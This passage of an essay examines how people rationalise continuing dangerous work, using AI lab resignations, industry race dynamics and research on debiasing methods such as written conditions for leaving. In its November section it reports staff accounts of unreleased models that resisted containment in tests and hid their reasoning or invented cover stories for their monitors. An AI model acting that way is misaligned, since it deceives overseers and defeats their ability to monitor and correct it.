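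He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His charge of irresponsibility was therefore about the race itself. He added that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. This comes close to describing motivated reasoning from the inside, though it is one man's impression of a company he had only recently joined.

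Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, but he kept his job. He said he believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is accurate, it counts against the idea that a stake in the company stops people from seeing the danger, since senior employees usually have the most shares. But this is his impression, not a survey, and a company known for worrying about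 safety may promote people who worry.

Researchers outside Anthropic had similar fears. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer to a question specifically about people losing control of advanced AI was 10%.

Coxon's resignation is also a test of whether people have more influence inside a company or outside it. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders had said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Leike's resignation had drawn no such response, nor had that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points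 out that this time senior people who still worked at the company backed the claim. By that account, Coxon's warning needed support from inside the company as well as a resignation to have this effect. Lichtenberg also thinks the timing helped, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He warns that a claim can spread to millions of people whether or not it is true.

Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down so that companies could build better safeguards. Many technology executives supported him. President Trump called the idea a "HOAX" that would help China. Amodei and Coxon could agree about the danger and still disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped, which is also a question of fact, though a very hard one to answer. For that reason, a software blogger,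 paddo (2026), was not quite right to conclude in *I Agree With Jacob* that if the chief executive agreed with the man who had just resigned, their disagreement had never been about the facts.

### The dispute in November

Some employees had reason to think they weren't allowed to join the argument. Researchers at Google DeepMind petitioned their managers to remove a clause from their contracts that banned them from criticising the company, even after leaving. Google said it didn't intend to enforce the clause against people who had left, and had begun removing it from new contracts, but it hadn't changed the old ones. One employee told The Washington Post that the purpose of an unenforceable clause was "to basically intimidate people" (The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). Researchers who say nothing may therefore not be content.

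On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Employees told her they feared executives would put profits first.

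Anonymous sources can't show what share of the staff feel this way, and worried employees are more likely to call a reporter. But these employees were worried about specific models they had worked with, whereas Hinton in 2015 was talking about something he expected decades later.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson also acknowledged that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". This matters because some people at both companies were discussing whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only in-house. That policy would protect the public from misuse, but a company could still use the models to build stronger ones.

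### Why people admit the danger and carry on

Ken Alibek avoided thinking about the harm his germ weapons would do, and Volkswagen's chief executive played down his company's fraud. Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, told the public that their industry might kill everyone. Minimising the harm can't explain how people who say this keep working.

An engineer can be honest about the danger of AI and still decide to stay at her company. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% with her company among the leaders and 12% without it. She can say so openly and still believe that her company makes people safer. But if the company also makes its rivals hurry, the chance without it might be only 8%, and then her company makes things worse. Her case for staying depends on the difference between the two figures and on how much of that difference is due to her, so admitting the 10% risk doesn't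 support it.

If she is rationalising, it is most likely in her estimate of the second figure, which nobody can check. Saying that competitors are less responsible is what Bandura called advantageous comparison, and saying that only governments can stop the race could be a way of displacing responsibility. Both statements may also be true. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and found that one of the interviewees' main difficulties in making sense of AI's effects on society was deciding who was responsible for them.

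She might also, like Bethe, work against some of her own convictions and know it. She might love the research, as Hinton did, or need the salary. Saying publicly that the work is dangerous might also relieve some of her discomfort, so that she feels less need to do anything else about it. This last idea is speculation, and the opposite is just as plausible, since saying publicly that her work may kill people would make that harder to forget.

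### A shared trap or a costless gesture

AI leaders who call for a joint slowdown while training new models may really be trapped, because each would prefer that everybody slowed down but would lose too much by slowing down alone. Or they may be asking for something they don't expect to get. They could say and do the same things in either case.

The table ranks four outcomes for a company with one rival, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under three sets of preferences.

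| Outcome | Trapped by competition | Needs assurance | Prefers the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the rival slows down | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither slows down | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only this company slows down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three companies will keep training as long as the rival does, because slowing down alone is the worst outcome for each of them. Any of them could sign a letter about coordination, since signing commits them to nothing. An observer therefore cannot tell which kind of company a developer is from its signature or its continued training.

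If its rival visibly slowed down, a company that needs assurance would slow down too. A company trapped in the race would be tempted to pull ahead, but would accept an enforceable agreement. A company that prefers the race would find fault with any agreement that looked likely to work.

Developers who really expect a race to end in extinction should be willing to stop if they are assured that their rivals will stop too, because the winner would also die. The exception is developers who think that the danger comes mainly from other people's AI and that their own company would build it safely. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff believed something like this. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence makes that belief much harder to defend.

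Wright observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs the government's permission to slow down, and that both have continued to train more powerful systems. OpenAI began training a model significantly stronger than its best public one on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter. A trapped company would do the same, so this doesn't prove that the signature was insincere. Anthropic's delay in pretraining is some evidence of willingness to slow down, but the company hasn't said how long the delay was or what it lost by delaying, and it might have lost almost nothing if the delay was short.

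Better evidence would come from conditional promises. A company could announce that it will stop training models above a certain level if named competitors do the same, and let outside inspectors check. It would give up little if the others refused but a lot if they accepted, so a company that was only making a gesture would have a reason to avoid such a promise. The voluntary mechanisms that Schulman asked for would be a start. Another test is whether companies take precautions that give rivals no advantage. If Newport is right that the companies could drop their riskiest agents without losing revenue, and they keep developing them anyway, competition can't be the reason.

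After Anthropic's shares went on sale, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and that it wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. This promise goes further than the letter because it doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But he didn't say how confident the company would have to be, or who would decide.

A company's response to a law could also be revealing, but only if the law binds the competitors the company says it fears. An executive could oppose a purely American pause, such as the one Sanders proposed, out of honest concern about China. Opposition to an agreement that also covered China and that inspectors could verify would be much harder to explain.

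## Methods for checking one's own reasons, and how well they work

An engineer who suspects she is rationalising can try to be objective, but that doesn't seem to be enough. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a real insider-trading case, then asked them in an anonymous survey who would win in the Supreme Court. In most of the classes, students had learned which side they were on no more than 40 minutes earlier. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those who had argued against it. In two of the six semesters, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

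Warnings don't seem to work much better. Babcock and colleagues, who ran the experiments on the Texas motorcycle case, found that telling people about the bias reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. People who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Someone who has read a lot about rationalisation may well react the same way.

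### Pledges

Scientists have often tried to bind themselves with public promises. In April 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists declared they would take no part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. Six of them, including Heisenberg, Hahn and Weizsäcker, had been prisoners at Farm Hall. In the mid-1980s, thousands of American academics pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1995 Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos half a century earlier, suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture.

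A pledge commits people before anyone offers them a job, and colleagues may notice if they go back on it. But it is very hard to tell whether pledges change what people do, because most people who sign would have refused the work anyway. The West Germans gave up little, since their government had already promised its allies not to make atomic weapons. The American academics gave up substantial funding, but the Pentagon found plenty of other researchers who wanted it.

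Superiors can also get round a vague promise by putting another duty first, as Ken Alibek's did when they placed his oath as an officer above his medical oath. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) calls a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians necessary but not sufficient.

### Arguing against oneself

In 1984 the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston gave research for and against the death penalty to students who had firm views on it. Asking students to weigh the evidence fairly did not reduce their tendency to favour the research they agreed with. Other students were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This *consider-the-opposite* instruction removed the bias. It probably worked better because it told the students exactly what to do.

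Babcock and colleagues tried a similar method on people with something to gain. Half of the business students had to list the weaknesses of their own side before guessing the judge's award in the motorcycle case. Of the pairs that made lists, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676, less than a quarter of the gap in the other pairs. The instructions also told students that judges' rulings often disappoint people on their side, so some may have adjusted their guesses in response to that warning. But warnings alone had failed before, so making the list probably mattered.

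Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, found a limit to the method. They gave a version of the same case to law students, who acted as lawyers for either the motorcyclist or the driver. Without a list of weaknesses, the motorcyclist's lawyers predicted an award $8,172 higher than the driver's lawyers did. With the list, the gap disappeared. But the list barely changed the gap between the settlements the two groups personally considered fair, which was $16,351 without the list and $15,684 with it.

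If this carries over to engineering, listing the weaknesses of her position might help Marta predict whether the review board will refuse a customer, but it might help her much less in deciding whether selling to that customer is acceptable.

Thinking of reasons why they might fail also did not reduce practising lawyers' overconfidence. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to name the least they hoped to achieve in a real case and to estimate their chance of achieving it. Their estimates averaged 64%, but only 57% of them succeeded. Some of the lawyers had to think of reasons why they might fail before giving their estimate, and their average confidence was 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers'.

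When the researchers asked lawyers for reasons, 18 declined to give any. The others usually began with the facts of the case or an unpredictable judge or jury, and only 3.2% of the first reasons concerned the skill, preparation or experience of either side's lawyers. People can apparently list weaknesses without mentioning their own.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people resist the method more when they are deeply invested in a real case. The lawyers may also have already thought about the weaknesses, and so learned nothing new from the exercise. Either explanation would make the method less useful to someone deciding whether to leave a job, who has a large stake and has probably been over the arguments many times.

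### Answering to an audience

People may think more carefully if they expect to explain themselves to somebody else. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that this happens only under fairly special conditions. Before they make up their minds, people have to know that they will be questioned by an audience whose opinion they don't know. They also have to believe that the audience is well informed and cares how they reached their view. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for better defences of their position.

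An engineer's conversation with her manager meets few of these conditions, because she usually knows what he wants to hear and has already taken the job. She would do better to explain her reasons to someone whose opinion she can't guess, before she accepts the job.

The benefit is uncertain even under good conditions. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of getting people to give up on losing projects, and reported that it helped to judge them on how they made their decisions instead of on the results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a 2021 attempt to replicate the work on accountability failed. The researchers had followed the original closely, then tried again with a stronger version.

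### Signatures, codes and courses

One of the best-known methods for making people more honest has been discredited. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people lied less on a form if they signed an honesty statement at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The method was easy to adopt. In 2020 the same researchers announced that they couldn't reproduce the effect. In 2021 other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of the paper's experiments, on car insurance customers, and the journal retracted the paper.

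Studies of business decisions give mixed support for codes of ethics, but the main test on software developers found no significant effect. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 students and 105 experienced professionals to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and gave them 11 dilemmas. About half read that the company's culture was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any dilemma.

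Both groups had heard that ethics mattered, which made it hard for the comparison to show an effect of the code. A code could also help an engineer who has already decided to refuse work, because she can show it to her manager, but this study didn't measure that.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen fraud. Nineteen students mentioned that scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write software to cheat a test. The printed counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students were willing, as were 42 of the 105 professionals. Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may teach developers more than a list of principles. They may be right, but nobody randomly assigned students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news could differ from their classmates in other ways.

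Chiodo teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, partly through real cases. His course grew out of a nine-minute talk he gave in 2015 to students who were about to visit a careers fair. He told them how to answer the argument that someone else will do the work if they don't. The students applauded, which had never happened to him in the middle of a course, and he has lectured on the subject every year since 2016. But attendance is voluntary, and there is no way to tell from applause whether anyone turned down a job.

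*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) reports three pilot studies of a more structured approach, with a company, a group of researchers and a group of students. Each participant wrote down the risks of an AI application, chose the most serious, and read it aloud while the others took notes without commenting. This should make it harder for a confident speaker to talk everyone else out of their doubts. However, the task was to find risks and recommend ways to reduce them, so participants weren't directly asked whether anyone should build the application at all.

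### Writing down a condition for leaving

A written condition for stopping might have helped Feynman at Los Alamos. The best evidence on whether such conditions work comes from business, where managers often keep spending money on failing products.

The results conflict. Simonson and Staw found that setting a minimum target in advance was one of the most effective ways to get people to change course. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested senior executives and found that rules they had chosen at a product's launch helped little. A predetermined rule worked better, as did bringing in a new decision-maker. None of the methods removed the bias completely.

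A rule that sets a minimum can make people more likely to continue a project that falls just below it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 business students the case of a new car part whose market share had slipped from 25.25% to 23.75%. Students who had a rule that the share must be at least 25% thought the results were less bad than the other students did, and were more likely to keep the product going. Liang attributes this to the rule giving them a new goal that was almost within reach. A condition for leaving a job should therefore be an event that clearly happens or doesn't, such as a particular sale, rather than a level that the company can narrowly miss.

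She should also give someone else a copy of her condition for leaving. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues contacted the lawyers in their study after the cases had ended, 66% said they had met their original goal, but only 57% had. People may also misremember a condition for leaving in their own favour.

None of these participants was deciding whether to leave a job because it harmed other people. A written condition could plausibly help with such a decision, but this still needs to be tested directly.

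### When the condition is met

Suppose that before Marta accepted the job, she had asked about the review board and written, "I will resign within a month if the company sells our system to any police force the board has rejected." Suppose she had also given a copy to a friend who works elsewhere. Ten months later, the board rejects a force that has tracked two journalists. The chief executive overrules the board and the sale goes ahead.

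Within a week Marta has new reasons to stay. The company has promised the board a binding veto from next year, and her manager wants her to help draft the rules. If she leaves, he will give her work to a contractor who has never shown interest in the board.

The contractor is a poor reason for Marta to change her mind. When she wrote the condition, she knew somebody would replace her and decided she would leave anyway. Unless she has learned something surprising about the replacement, she is giving an old argument more weight because she now needs a reason to stay.

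The veto is different because she couldn't have known about it, and it might be worth staying for. But the people promising it have just overruled the board, so she could ask herself whether she would accept this job today, as an outsider, because of that promise. She could also ask the friend who has the copy, and tell him the case for leaving as carefully as the case for staying.

If she stays, she needs a new condition with a date, such as resigning if the veto isn't in force by the end of March. She should also decide now what she will do if the company asks for another three months. Robert Wilson's group at Los Alamos kept working after its own deadline, the United Nations conference, had passed.

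The written condition makes it difficult for Marta to believe that her new reason was her reason all along, though it doesn't show whether the new reason is a good one.

### Asking people with no stake, and having less at stake

Some business research supports handing the decision to somebody else. In a study by Boulding and colleagues, new decision-makers were the least committed to failing products, and Dunegan found conditional support for the idea in a working organisation. But in Liang's experiment, even students who hadn't launched the product wanted to continue when it had only just missed its target.

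An engineer usually has to decide for herself whether to resign, but she can ask others for advice. Jim Detert and Sean Martin, who study moral disengagement, recommend consulting a trusted colleague who will object to rationalisations, or including someone with nothing to gain in group decisions. According to Darden, the business school where they teach, Martin has also given students a laminated list of common excuses to use in challenging each other. These suggestions are sensible, but they aren't experimental findings. An outsider's question may not be enough to change what someone does. Ted Taylor went on designing nuclear weapons for years after his mother, who had no stake in them, asked him an excellent question.

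Secrecy can make it impossible to ask an outsider. People also tend to choose advisers who will sympathise, and tell them only one side.

Experiments give better support to the idea that people are more honest with themselves when they have less at stake. Detert, Martin and their colleagues found that people were more likely to excuse breaking their own standards when they had more to gain. An engineer could keep enough savings to live on for six months, avoid a mortgage that only her present salary would cover, or leave before she owns a large block of shares, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. These precautions would make it easier for her to act on a doubt, but it is less clear whether they would make her judgement of the work more accurate.

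Giving up a bonus may not remove an engineer's bias. Spamann's students had nothing to gain from their predictions, but arguing for one side still biased them. Stark and Milyavsky also cite an experiment in which a €100 reward for accuracy failed to reduce the bias. An engineer who gives up her bonus still has a team, a project and a reputation that could sway her judgement. If Festinger was right, lower pay could even strengthen her need to believe in the work.

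### Rejecting a sound reason

In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish between persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early. Most of the methods described here are meant to prevent the first mistake. Someone who takes them seriously could easily make the second by treating every convenient conclusion as false.

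Engineers who want to stay in their jobs may be biased towards believing that they should. This bias makes their conviction much weaker evidence that they should stay, but it doesn't turn it into evidence that they should leave. Suppose 200 engineers want to stay, and 100 of them have a sound reason to. Of those 100, 95 find it. Of the other 100, 60 talk themselves into a bad reason. Of the 155 engineers who are now convinced that they should stay, 95, or 61%, are right. If only 10 of the second group had fooled themselves, 90% of the convinced engineers would be right. But even with the stronger bias, if all 155 resigned because their conclusion was suspiciously convenient, most of them would be making a mistake.

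The figures are invented, but Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study of lawyers shows that pessimistic judgements can be wrong too. The 65 least confident lawyers put their chances of meeting their goals at 27% on average, but 48% of them succeeded.

Departures can also make a project worse, because the people who refuse may be the ones who would have done most to limit the harm, as in Schneider and colleagues' laboratory labour market. Engineers who write down conditions for leaving are probably more careful than most of their colleagues. If only they do this, they will be the ones who leave, and the project will lose the people most likely to object to the next bad decision.

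This argument appeals to anyone who wants to stay, but Marta can check it against her own record. If she has persuaded the board to refuse a customer, or changed the software so that the police can't search for a phone without a warrant, a less careful replacement might do more harm. If she has done nothing of the kind in ten months, the contractor who would replace her could hardly do less to prevent harm.
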